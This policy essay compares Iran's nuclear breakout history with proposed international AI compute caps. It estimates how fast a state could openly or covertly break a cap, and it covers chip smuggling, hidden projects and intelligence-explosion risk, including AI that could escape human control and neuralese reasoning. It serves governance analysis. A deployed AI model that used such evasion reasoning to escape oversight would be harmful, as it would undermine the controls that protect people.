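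In May 2019 Iran began to break the limits in steps. It told the IAEA in advance, and the agency began to confirm the breaches in July. By June 2020 Iran was enriching to 4.5%, was using several hundred advanced centrifuges, and held 1,088 kg of uranium enriched to between 2% and 4.5%, more than five times what the deal allowed. Its officials promised to return to the limits if the other parties delivered sanctions relief.

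The Arms Control Association saw this as bargaining because the steps were open, gradual and reversible. A 2020 State Department report also found that Iran was not doing work relevant to building a weapon. JINSA, which opposed the deal, agreed that Iran was building up "counterpressure" but still considered this dangerous because breakout time had fallen to about four months. In July 2020 an explosion hit a centrifuge assembly plant at Natanz. JINSA estimated that the explosion would delay a large expansion by at least a year but would not lengthen breakout time, which depended on machines and uranium that Iran already had.

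In February 2021 Iran ended the extra monitoring it had accepted under the nuclear deal, leaving only ordinary IAEA safeguards, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026). By June it had more than a thousand advanced centrifuges, which enriched three to five times as fast as the old ones, and was enriching uranium to 60%. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said that "only countries making bombs are reaching this level", as quoted in Levite's *Can a Credible Nuclear Breakout Time With Iran Be Restored?* (2021).

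The Biden administration tried to bring both countries back into the deal, but the talks eventually failed. By mid-2021 the negotiators had settled the order in which each side would act, and Iran had reluctantly accepted that some American sanctions would stay. They still disagreed about what each side would have to do. The original terms had also become less valuable because Iran now knew how to run better centrifuges. State Department officials expected its breakout time to be less than a year even if it returned to full compliance. Levite, a former senior official at Israel's atomic energy commission, wanted Iran to store those centrifuges in a third country until 2031. He thought a year would have been enough for a diplomatic response to a breakout, but that diplomacy was much less likely to succeed in three months.

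American officials supplied most of the estimates for these years. Reuters' *Iran can make fissile material for a bomb 'in about 12 days'* (2023) reports the February 2023 estimate, and an earlier edition of the Congressional Research Service briefing gives the March estimate.

| Date | Breakout time | Estimate by | What governments were doing |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | About 12 months | Dan Coats, director of national intelligence | US sanctions in force; Iran within the limits |
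| June 2020 | 3–6 months | Arms Control Association | US tightening sanctions; Iran breaching the limits in steps |
| February 2021 | About 3 months | Levite | New US administration seeking talks |
| March 2022 | As little as 1 week | A State Department official | Talks on reviving the deal |
| February 2023 | About 12 days | Colin Kahl, Defense Department | Talks stalled; US sanctions still in force |
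| March 2023 | 10–15 days | Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The same |
| May 2025 | Probably under 1 week | Defense Intelligence Agency | New US–Iran talks, with a deadline |

The 60% uranium explains most of the final drop. A plant that starts with 1,000 atoms of natural uranium has to remove about 988 of them to reach 60%, and only about four more to reach 90%.

By 2022 the deal's own measure, breakout time, implied that no warning was left, and other governments tolerated this for more than three years. In 2015 Michael Eisenstadt had expected inspectors to need one to two weeks to detect a breakout at a declared site. If Iran needed only a week, it could complete the breakout before anyone had confirmed the evidence or met to discuss it.

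After enriching enough uranium, Iran would still have needed to build the bomb, which a State Department official in April 2022 thought would take about a year. Milley said in 2023 that Iran could produce a weapon in "several months", but did not explain the estimate. American intelligence agencies also judged that Iran's supreme leader had not restarted the weapons programme he suspended in 2003. Governments were now relying on their ability to detect weapons work, which is much easier to hide than a large enrichment plant. The deal had banned such work, but Levite reports that the parties never implemented that section. In their annual threat assessment for 2024, the American intelligence agencies still said that Iran was not doing the key work needed for a testable device. Other assessments in 2024 and 2025 left that statement out.

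In September 2020 JINSA urged Washington to threaten military action if Iran enriched to 20%, added enrichment capacity, interfered with inspectors or returned to the original design of its Arak reactor. By June 2021 Iran had done the first three. Washington had not adopted JINSA's list, and there were no air strikes on the enrichment plants until 2025. What happened does not show whether a clearer threat would have restrained Iran or brought the war forward by four years.

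### The strikes of June 2025

In March 2025 Trump, back in office, offered Iran talks and set a 60-day deadline for a deal. Talks began in Oman on 12 April but produced no agreement by the deadline. On 12 June the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations for the first time since 2005. Iran told the agency the same day about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June. Israel began bombing Iran that morning, so the inspectors never went, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). American forces joined on 22 June, attacking Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan.

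Crisis Group was right that an attack would need neither UN approval nor much time. The campaign lasted 12 days, but it began almost six years after inspectors first confirmed that Iran had exceeded the limits.

The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating (Murphy 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). CSIS's *Disruption or Dismantlement* cites Grossi's view that it was "extremely unlikely" that any centrifuges at the three sites had survived. American officials estimated that the strikes had set the programme as a whole back about two years, while a leaked Defense Intelligence Agency report estimated a few months. Official documents were still inconsistent months later. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Military Operations Against Iran's Missile and Nuclear Programs* (2026) notes that one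 American strategy document described the programme as "significantly degraded" and another as "obliterated".

What happened to the uranium is less clear. The IAEA estimates that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg enriched to up to 60% and 184.1 kg enriched to up to 20%. The 440.9 kg contains up to about 265 kg of uranium-235, enough for about ten bombs. Vice President Vance at first suggested that Iran had moved the material before the American attack, but Trump and other officials later indicated that it had stayed at the sites. Iran's foreign minister said in March 2026 that it was "under the rubble" and that Iran had no plan to recover it. The 60% uranium likely survived, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reports that the IAEA cannot establish how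 much uranium there is now, what form it is in, or where it is.

Vance and Secretary of State Marco Rubio argued that the mission had succeeded regardless of where the uranium was, because Iran had lost the plants it would need to turn it into a weapon. This is a fair point as long as Iran has no other enrichment plant, but even a small one would be enough to finish the enrichment. By the standard formula for enrichment work, and assuming that the plant discards uranium at 20%, producing one bomb's worth from 60% material takes about 60 separative work units (SWU), compared with about 5,000 from natural uranium. A single cascade of 170 of Iran's oldest centrifuges could do this in a little over four months, and a cascade of machines three to five times as productive would need four to six weeks. The IAEA does not know exactly where the Isfahan plant is or whether it contains any nuclear material.

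The attacks also stopped inspections completely, as Grossi told the IAEA's board that September (IAEA, 2025). Until then, inspectors had been able to verify how much enriched uranium Iran had. The strikes lengthened Iran's breakout time by destroying centrifuges, but the loss of inspections also lengthened the time other governments would need to notice a new attempt, so usable warning may have become shorter.

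In May 2026 American intelligence reportedly estimated that Iran would need nine months to a year to make a bomb, the same as after the 2025 strikes, according to Particle News' *U.S. Intelligence Says Iran's Nuclear Timeline Unchanged After Strikes*, a summary of press reports. That figure covers both the uranium and the device, so it is not directly comparable with the one week estimated in May 2025, which was for the uranium alone. Earlier estimates for the device alone were "several months" and about a year. Depending on which of those was right, the strikes may have added most of a year or almost nothing.

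### Snapback after six years

France, Germany and Britain started snapback on 28 August 2025 by declaring that Iran was not complying with the deal. Russia and China tried and failed to stop it, and the sanctions returned on 28 September, according to 860 AM The Answer's *Long, fraught timeline of Iran nuclear tensions*. Hayden and colleagues had expected the Security Council to argue for months before acting, but the negotiators had designed snapback to prevent such a delay, and the Council stage took only the 30 days allotted to it.

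Deciding to use snapback was the slow part. The Europeans waited until more than six years after the first confirmed breach and two months after the bombing. The legal basis for restoring the old sanctions was due to lapse in October 2025, and that deadline probably influenced their timing more than Iran's breakout time did. They may also have held back because they could use snapback only once and risked losing whatever limits Iran still observed.

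The sanctions froze Iranian assets abroad and halted arms deals, and the Iranian currency fell. But the sanctions did not bring the inspectors back. On 9 September, during the 30-day period, Iran signed an agreement with the IAEA in Cairo on how to resume inspections. By November it had done nothing to carry out the agreement and had declared it void. The threat of sanctions may have helped to produce the agreement, but once they were in force Iran had less to gain by honouring it.

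### The war of 2026

The United States and Iran resumed talks in February 2026, while Washington assembled the region's largest fleet of warplanes in decades, according to PBS's *A timeline of tensions over Iran's nuclear program* (2026). A new round of talks was due in Geneva on 26 February. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Arms Control Association's *Trump Strikes Iran Amid Nuclear Talks* covers the opening of the war, which had several aims besides the nuclear one.

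Trump listed preventing an Iranian nuclear weapon among the war's objectives, but no public evidence showed a breakout under way. Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, testified on 18 March that Iran had not resumed enrichment, according to the April edition of the Congressional Research Service briefing. American intelligence did judge that, before the attack, Iran had intended to try to rebuild its nuclear facilities. Breakout time alone would not have predicted that governments would tolerate a growing stockpile from 2019 to 2025, or that two of them would go to war in 2026, when no public evidence showed that Iran was enriching at all.

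The new strikes seem to have done little direct damage to the nuclear programme. In early March the IAEA examined satellite images and saw no damage to facilities containing nuclear material, except at the entrances to Natanz. In June the two governments signed a memorandum in which Iran reaffirmed that it would not procure or develop nuclear weapons. The memorandum also extended a ceasefire by 60 days for negotiations on the nuclear programme, according to Outlook India's *US-Iran interim deal faces first test after Switzerland peace talks postponed* (2026). The ceasefire collapsed on 8 July.

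Inspectors have learned very little since. *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a statement to the IAEA's board published by the British government, says that Iran had allowed no access to any nuclear facility over the preceding months. In the next quarter the agency inspected only Bushehr, an undamaged power plant. Murphy reports that on 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany jointly accused Iran of "stonewalling" and told the board that the agency had lost track of the highly enriched uranium for a year and a half.

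Iran has meanwhile threatened to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which it has promised not to build nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *Country Resources* describes this threat as a response to the attacks. Stephen N R reports in *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb while inspectors are kept out?* that Iran has also raised the prospect of enriching uranium to 90%. These threats may be more bargaining, like the breaches of 2019, but inspectors could see what Iran was doing then and cannot now.

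### How far the forecasts were right

Nobody found out whether a year was enough. Iran was a year from having enough uranium for a bomb only while it kept to the deal or had barely begun to breach it. By the time other governments were most worried that it would dash for a bomb, they would have had only days to respond. The six-year delay before the strikes is therefore poor evidence that governments would have wasted a year's warning in a real emergency. Governments can wait a long time when they see no emergency, and for most of those years American intelligence agencies were telling Washington that Iran was not building a bomb.

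The critics were right to expect small steps but less accurate about what would cause the delay. Hayden and colleagues expected months of checking and disputed access, but Iran announced its main breaches and the IAEA soon confirmed them. Landau came closer, because governments knew the facts and still had to decide how much they mattered. Neither forecast allowed for the United States leaving the deal first. The American withdrawal let Iran present its breaches as a response to American sanctions, and made it harder to treat them as the start of a breakout. This excuse does not cover everything Iran did. Levite lists undeclared nuclear material, delayed inspections and false answers to the IAEA, and argues that the withdrawal can hardly justify them.

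Crisis Group's strongest prediction was that a short breakout time would not make Iran rush to build a bomb. Iran spent about three years within weeks of having enough material for one, and there is no public evidence that it tried to build it. Fear of an attack may have been part of the reason, in which case the ability to strike quickly helped deter Iran long before anyone used it. But Crisis Group also expected that enriching uranium above civilian levels would cause alarm and bring a firm response. Iran's enrichment to 60% in 2021 caused great alarm, but the air strikes did not come until four years later.

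In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage draws a similar conclusion for AI. He favours an international inspectorate for large data centres, but observes that Iran was bombed even though almost nobody doubted the IAEA's main findings. The remaining dispute was over whether Iran had decided to build a weapon. The United States and Israel apparently disagreed about this, and inspectors could not easily settle it. Brundage also thinks it plausible that the crisis would not have happened if the JCPOA had still been in place.

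A state that wanted to weaken a compute cap could copy Iran's method, exceeding the limit in small steps, announcing each one and offering to reverse it in return for concessions. Waiting would probably be riskier for the other governments than it was with Iran, because extra chips can keep training better models throughout the negotiations, while uranium enriched to 60% can sit in a tunnel for years without becoming a weapon.

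## How long an open violation of a compute cap would take

A government that openly broke a compute cap would start with chips that others already knew about. The length of its first training run would follow from simple arithmetic:

training time = FLOP needed ÷ (number of chips × speed of each chip × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of its top speed that a chip sustains in real training. Chips lose much of the rest while they wait for data from memory or from one another. Suppose that an H100 can perform 10^15 operations a second and that utilisation is 40%. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of AI models from outside the companies, guessed at about 40% for Anthropic's models in a forum discussion that backslashN (2026) opened in *backslashN's Shortform*. A state with 100,000 H100s would then need about a month for a run of 10^26 FLOP:

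100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 FLOP a second

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

The same sum for other stocks of chips gives these times:

| H100s | 10^24 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 500 years | 5,000 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 8 years | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 290 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 290 days |
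| 1,000,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days | 29 days |

The 16 H100s that MIRI's draft treaty allows outside monitored buildings would take five years to reach its limit of 10^24 FLOP. If the government hosting the monitored buildings expelled the inspectors and used 100,000 of the chips inside, it would pass that limit in seven hours. A cap on chips can therefore delay an open violation by years, which a cap on training runs alone cannot do. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their methods for detecting covert violations do not prevent overt ones, for which they rely on export controls and enforcement.

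The times in the table depend on its assumptions about chip speed. Chips work faster when they calculate with less precise numbers. According to Nesov, switching from a 16-bit to an 8-bit format usually doubles a chip's speed, and on Nvidia's newer Rubin chips the gain is 4.4-fold. With a doubling, a violator that could train well in the 8-bit format would finish a 290-day run in 145 days. But the formula covers only the training run. The violator would also need time to take the chips away from their current users, prepare the data, and then post-train and test the model.

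### How many operations the violator would need

Nobody knows how much computing power it takes to train an AI that could escape human control or give one country a decisive advantage. The best available guide is how much the strongest existing models took. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), reports that most of its Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. Many took considerably less, and outside estimates had typically been too high. According to backslashN, an Anthropic employee later clarified that the figure includes post-training.

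With 100,000 H100s, a state that knew Anthropic's methods could repeat a run of that size in about a month. A government with a leading AI company in its country could skip that run by taking over the company's existing models. It would still have to develop models more capable than the current best, and nobody knows how much more capable they would need to be.

backslashN called Kaplan's figure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on monitoring computing power. Plan A makes new algorithms public on the assumption that only large, monitored clusters could make dangerous use of them. If frontier models need fewer chips than Plan A's designers thought, that assumption will fail sooner. Nesov replied that the word "most" means the strongest Claude models may have taken more compute. He supposes that one of them, Fable 5.0, took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and that the larger model whose training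 Anthropic has put off until January 2027 would take about 1.5 × 10^27.

Nesov's numbers are guesses, and Kaplan's figure showed that his earlier ones, among others, were too high. But the length of an open violation depends less on these numbers than on how many chips are used. On 100,000 H100s, the two runs would take about three months and 14 months. On a million, they would take nine days and six weeks.

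Developing a frontier model also takes more computing power than the final training run, because the company first runs many experiments. In Dean and Larsen's example, the company uses about two-thirds of its computing power for capabilities research. Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A state that only wanted to copy an existing model could skip most of the experiments. A state that wanted to overtake everyone else would need them, so for that state the times in the table are closer to a minimum.

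### How software progress shortens the clock

The number of operations needed for a given capability keeps falling. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, which halves the operations needed about every 4.6 months. Training time falls in proportion, so a state that would have needed 12 months to break out when the treaty took effect would need two months if it started a year later, and ten days if it started a year after that.

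The same trend would weaken MIRI's limit on training runs. The limit is 10^24 FLOP, and most Claude models of 2026 were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times that limit. If methods kept improving sixfold a year, a legal run could match a 10^26 FLOP model of 2026 after about two and a half years.

Other estimates are lower. Scher and colleagues use threefold a year. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured the gains by experiment. They took a published model recipe and a public text dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on combinations of these recipes and datasets, and scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. In runs of 10^19 FLOP, better data had cut the compute needed by a factor of 12 and better model recipes by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold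 a year.

| Software progress per year | Computing power needed halves every | A 12-month breakout time after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9-fold (from Patel and Han) | 13 months | 6.4 months | 3.4 months |
| Threefold (used by Scher and colleagues) | 7.6 months | 4 months | 6 weeks |
| Sixfold (Ho and colleagues) | 4.6 months | 2 months | 10 days |

The low figure probably understates what a state with a large stock of chips would gain. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many new methods help little or not at all in small training runs and much more in large ones. In an example with invented numbers, one technique improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 FLOP and by a factor of four at 10^25. Patel and Han worked well below 10^20 FLOP. They also left out reinforcement learning, the later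 stage of training in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores.

Evidence from late 2026 suggests that progress has sped up. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, studied figures OpenAI had published on how badly 13 of its models predict unseen text before any post-training. This error has been falling about seven times faster since February 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Larger training runs could account for part of this, so it does not show a sevenfold speed-up in software.

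AI may itself be speeding up AI research. Anthropic's safety policy treats AI research as dramatically accelerated once capabilities improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, provided AI is plausibly the reason. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concludes from an outside investigation of the company that Anthropic seems to have already met this threshold. If software progress alone went twice as fast as Ho and colleagues estimated, the yearly gain would be 36-fold instead of sixfold, and a 12-month breakout time would shrink to about ten days within a year.

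Software progress also shortens the long times at the top of the first table. If software efficiency improves sixfold a year, the owner of 16 H100s would finish sooner by waiting about 15 months than by starting a five-year run today. The new methods would need a ninth of the computing power, so the run would take less than seven months and the whole process about 21 months. The saving would be smaller if the new methods worked poorly on so few chips, which is likely given Davidson's point about scale. Still, a limit on chips adds years of delay only if something also holds back software progress.

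### What a ban on research would change

MIRI's draft tries to do this by making research towards more capable AI illegal. If the ban worked perfectly, the number of operations needed would stay the same, and a 12-month breakout time would remain 12 months. If the ban only halved the pace of progress, so that a sixfold gain took two years instead of one, the breakout time would fall to about five months after one year and two months after two years.

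Scher and colleagues think such a ban is enforceable because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people worldwide can do the work. Governments would interview these researchers, protect whistleblowers and use their intelligence services. The treaty allows medium-sized training runs, and inspectors would check that these used only approved methods. An unfamiliar method in one of them would be evidence of forbidden research.

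Patel and Han's results point to a weakness in any ban that focuses on algorithms. In their experiments, collecting text more widely and filtering it better produced a larger gain than changing the algorithms. Some of that data work looks like ordinary web search or data cleaning, and many more people know how to do it.

An open violator would drop the research ban along with the other restrictions, but this would save fairly little time if research only returned to its old speed. Suppose the violator faced a 12-month training run and its methods began improving sixfold a year from the first day. Its fastest plan would be to do research for four months and then train for a little under seven, for a total of about ten and a half months. The ban would have had most of its effect before the violation, by keeping the required run from getting shorter than 12 months.

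The calculation changes if AI does the research. A state with a large stock of chips could use them to run huge numbers of AI researchers, which might improve its methods far faster than sixfold a year. Scher and colleagues expect that this feedback loop could produce superintelligence in months or a couple of years. For such a state, the relevant time is the length of the intelligence explosion, which could be quite different from the length of one training run.

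### The dry-tinder argument

Tom Davidson wrote Forethought's critique of Plan A in July 2026. He compares the chips that would accumulate under the plan to dry tinder, which does no harm until a fire reaches it. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in computing power would make an intelligence explosion about five times faster. Davidson applies that estimate to the growth in chips that Plan A would allow after it pauses software progress around 2030. If an explosion would have taken a year in 2030, the results are:

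| If the deal breaks down in | Computing power compared with 2030 | Speed of the explosion | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1× | 1× | 1 year |
| 2033 | 100× | 5 × 5 = 25× | About two weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000× | 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625× | About 14 hours |

Banned algorithms would accumulate too. Under Plan A, companies may keep researching new algorithms but must publish them, and an international consortium decides which are too dangerous to use. A government that broke the deal could start using all the banned ones at once. The number of companies and countries with enough chips and knowledge to attempt an explosion would also grow through the 2030s. Davidson worries that each would be tempted to go first if it suspected another was about to.

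The figure for 2040 is hard to believe. More chips cannot shorten every step of research, since some experiments take a fixed time and researchers need the results of one before they can design the next. If such steps took up only a tenth of the original year, the explosion would last about seven weeks in 2033 and a little over five in 2040. The fivefold estimate may also not hold across a 10,000-fold increase in computing power, which is far beyond anyone's experience. But even five weeks is short, given that the Iran deal's procedure for getting inspectors into one suspicious building could take 24 days.

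How much the extra speed matters depends on how dangerous an explosion would be anyway. Davidson grants that making an explosion a hundred times faster could hardly make things worse if it were already 99% likely to kill everyone at its original speed. He worries about the case in which a shortage of chips would have prevented any explosion and the risk of extinction was 10%. Plan A's chips could then cause the event that the plan is meant to prevent.

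The AI Futures Project accepts that the chips would be dangerous if the deal failed, and relies on each side's ability to destroy the other's data centres. It still wants more chips because they allow safer designs. With plenty of computing power, developers can use large models that reason in text people can read. With less, they would face pressure to use smaller models that reason in neuralese, strings of numbers that nobody can interpret. Chips are also easier than algorithms to keep from a covert project, because algorithms can leak, while chips sit in buildings that guards can watch.

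Davidson proposes freezing hardware instead, with governments banning new data centres and chip factories and letting AI improve slowly through better software. He concedes both of the project's points about safety and leaks. To limit the leaks, he suggests better information security and a preference for methods that work well only in very large runs or on the approved projects' own hardware. His main argument for starting with a freeze is that it is easier to reverse. If slow software progress turned out to be too risky, governments could add chips later, whereas they would be very reluctant to destroy data centres after years of construction. He is not sure which plan is safer but leans towards beginning with the freeze.

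In the training-time formula, Plan A lets the number of chips grow and holds the FLOP needed steady, while Davidson's freeze holds the number of chips steady and lets the FLOP needed fall as software improves. A hundred times as many chips would shorten a 290-day run to less than three days, and two and a half years of software progress at sixfold a year would have about the same effect. The freeze would therefore give more warning than Plan A only if governments kept software progress to a small fraction of its recent pace, and they can count chips much more easily than they can measure ideas. The freeze looks better against an intelligence explosion, because a violator would have far fewer chips on which to run AI researchers.

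### What delaying a training run buys

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, which was a small test of holding back training without holding back research. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The delay was meant to improve the security of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the quality of its alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial", since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

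When the AI Futures Project ran the delay through its model of AI progress, dangerous capabilities arrived a median of only two to three days later (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). That is about an hour and a half for each day without pretraining. Lifland thinks the model somewhat underestimates the effect.

The number is so small mainly because research continues. During the six weeks, Anthropic's staff and AI systems keep looking for better methods with the models they already have, and they can run experiments on the chips that would have been pretraining the new model. At sixfold a year, six weeks of progress cuts the computing power needed by about 19%, so a 90-day run would take 73 days. This alone recovers 17 of the 42 lost days. The number is also small because the delay happens only once, while reaching dangerous capabilities will probably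 take several more models.

Estimates for other measures fit this explanation. Amodei has proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new frontier model in its own research, and Anthropic is trying out a 14-day version. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested such periods in the AI Futures Project's model. They found that the періods had a modest effect because researchers keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Dean and Larsen would go further and limit the computing power that companies devote to capabilities research.

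| Measure | Estimated delay | To what | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | 2–3 days | Dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day wait before using each new model for research | About 2 weeks | AI that fully automates AI research | Lifland |
| The same | 37 days | Superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait | 126 days | Superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
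| Capabilities research limited to 15% of computing power from January 2027 | About a year | The intelligence explosion | Dean and Larsen |

A 14-day wait has a larger effect than a six-week delay because it applies to every new model, so the lost time adds up. The limit on research has the largest effect because it directly slows the search for better methods. The AI Futures Project or people using its model produced nearly all of these estimates, so they are not independent. Lifland also stresses that the uncertainty is large. The ranking of the measures is more believable than the exact number of days.

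Amodei and Lifland can both be right, because they are measuring different things. Six weeks is a long time to hold back a product when competitors are a few months behind, but it is weak evidence of when AI will become dangerous. The estimate also omits other steps Anthropic is taking. In the discussion under StanislavKrym's post, one reader of Amodei's essay points out that the company is moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work, which could slow its progress more than the delay does.

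The same reasoning applies to a state that has broken a cap. If other governments only interrupted its big training run for six weeks, they might gain just a few days of time, as long as its researchers still had good models and enough chips for experiments. They would gain more time against a state that had obeyed a research ban for years, because it would have fewer recent methods to fall back on and would depend more on that first run.

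## How long a hidden project would take

A government could also claim to obey a cap but leave some of its chips out of the declared count and use them for a small, secret research project, helped by any new methods that leaked from the rest of the world. The project would have far fewer chips than an open violator, but nobody would try to stop it while it stayed hidden. The AI Futures Project studied this case when it designed Plan A, and concluded that a covert Chinese project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion.

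### How many chips a state could hide

The AI Futures Project's supplement on covert projects supposes that China begins diverting chips a year before the deal. It estimates with 80% confidence that, if both countries acted competently, China could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without the United States getting unambiguous evidence of a violation. The AI Futures Project assumes that the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so China's share would be 200,000 to 2.8 million.

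Other figures also appear in discussions of Plan A:

| Hidden H100-equivalents | Share of 200 million | What the figure is |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 to 2.8 million | 0.1–1.4% | The supplement's 80% interval |
| 500,000 | 0.25% | The covert project in one branch of the scenario |
| 1.5 million | 0.75% | The median estimate, before allowing for detection |
| 3 million | 1.5% | Astral Codex Ten's figure for untraced chips |

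The 1.5 million chips and the 1.5% are different amounts, and one is twice the other. Astral Codex Ten says American auditors could be confident of covering at least 98.5% of chips, so the remaining 1.5% is close to a worst case and roughly matches the top of the supplement's interval. The figures are compatible as estimates of hidden chips, but less so as explanations of the decade. Astral Codex Ten associates the decade with the 1.5%, while the AI Futures Project explains it using a stock one-sixth that size.

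Larsen (2026) says in *Plan A*, a list of open research questions published the day after the scenario, that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain.

### What chip smuggling suggests

The best real evidence comes from chip smuggling. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the world's AI chips, estimates that smugglers had still moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about 3% of the world's stock at the time, or twice the top of the AI Futures Project's range. It is about as much computing power as the American company xAI owned, and more than the scenario gives its covert project in 2029.

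Epoch AI estimated this figure in two ways. The first was to add up the chips in indictments and press investigations, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjust the total for false allegations and undetected smuggling, which gave about 530,000. The second was to multiply the number of sellers in China's grey market by the volume each seemed to handle, which gave about 700,000. The biggest unknown in the first method is the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch AI guessed a quarter, partly by analogy with tax evasion, but allowed for anything from 10% to 80%.

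The comparison with Plan A is not exact. The AI Futures Project counts only what China could divert without leaving unambiguous evidence, but journalists or prosecutors had already found signs of nearly half of Epoch AI's total. If all the chips in those allegations reached China, the unnoticed remainder would be about 360,000, or 1.6% of the world's stock, which is only slightly above the AI Futures Project's range. The smuggled chips also arrived over two years and went to many buyers, while a covert project would need them under unified control.

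A treaty might work better than export controls have. American officials have had to enforce the controls mostly from outside China, where selling restricted chips is not illegal. Plan A would remove much of that handicap by sharing control of new chips and placing auditors on site. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips made up about a third of all the AI computing power in China. Chinese companies can use those chips fairly openly today, but to hide the same share from on-site auditors, China would have to keep a third of its computing power out of ordinary business.

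But a state is a more capable opponent than a smuggler. It has more money and can order its officials to keep quiet, and China makes AI chips domestically. A state would also know that a deal was coming. Chips already smuggled would be missing from the sales records the treaty's auditors started with, although they would be old by 2029. One reader of the scenario believes most AI chips fail after about five years of use, while a researcher at MIRI knows of no good estimate of how long they last.

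I would not say that the smuggling record refutes the 1.4% figure, which depends on enforcement that nobody has tried.

 It does show that 3% is a reasonable case to plan for, and in 2029 that would be about 6 million chips.

### Where the decade comes from

In the scenario, the pause takes full effect in early 2030, when the leading companies would otherwise have been about a year from superintelligence. The hidden project doesn't reach superintelligence until around 2044. One reader asked the AI Futures Project why the hidden project would need more than ten years to do one year's work, especially since Plan A makes companies publish their methods.

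One argument that a hidden project would be slow is that AI progress depends on chips. About half of the world's 200 million H100-equivalents would otherwise be doing AI research, and the hidden project would have 500,000, or 1/200 as many as that half. Those would be plenty for a single training run, since they could finish one of 10^26 FLOP in six days. But the project would be short of chips for experiments and, later, for running large numbers of AI researchers.

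A calculation much cruder than the AI Futures Project's model gives a similar answer. Suppose that doubling the efficiency of the methods is worth as much as doubling the chips. The hidden project then catches up with 100 million chips once its methods are 200 times as efficient. In a discussion of a smaller hidden project, with 100,000 chips, one of the scenario's authors imagined it improving its algorithms between tenfold and a hundredfold in about ten years. A hundredfold gain over ten years is 1.58-fold a year, so:

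years to catch up = log(100 million ÷ hidden chips) ÷ log(yearly software gain)

log(200) ÷ log(1.58) = 11.5 years

Adding the year of work that the leading companies had left brings the total to between 12 and 13 years. At the lower rate, tenfold in ten years, catching up alone would take 23 years. The same formula gives these catch-up times for other stocks of chips and for the faster rates of software progress that researchers have estimated for recent years:

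| Hidden H100-equivalents | 1.58-fold a year | Threefold a year | Sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 13.5 years | 5.7 years | 3.5 years |
| 500,000 | 11.5 years | 4.8 years | 3.0 years |
| 1.5 million | 9.1 years | 3.8 years | 2.3 years |
| 2.8 million | 7.8 years | 3.3 years | 2.0 years |
| 6 million | 6.1 years | 2.6 years | 1.6 years |

Increasing the number of hidden chips twelvefold, from 500,000 to 6 million (an estimate based on smuggling), only cuts the project's time roughly in half. If software improves threefold a year, the time falls by more than half without any extra chips.

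The formula leaves out several things. Some methods work poorly on small numbers of chips, which would slow the hidden project down. AI that helped with the research would speed it up, probably by more each year. Also, no single company would have had all 100 million research chips. If the leading company had a fifth of them, a hidden project with 500,000 chips would catch up with it in eight years at the slowest rate in the table.

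### Ideas from outside

The decade therefore depends on keeping software progress slow everywhere, because a hidden project can use other people's discoveries. Plan A takes a risk by requiring companies to publish their research. The requirement is partly meant to discourage research, since a company gains less from a discovery that its competitors can copy at once. But many researchers like to publish, so the requirement could attract them. According to a comment on the AI Futures Project's announcement, Romeo Dean, who co-wrote the scenario, found this argument persuasive and accepted that regulation would have to be the main way to slow progress.

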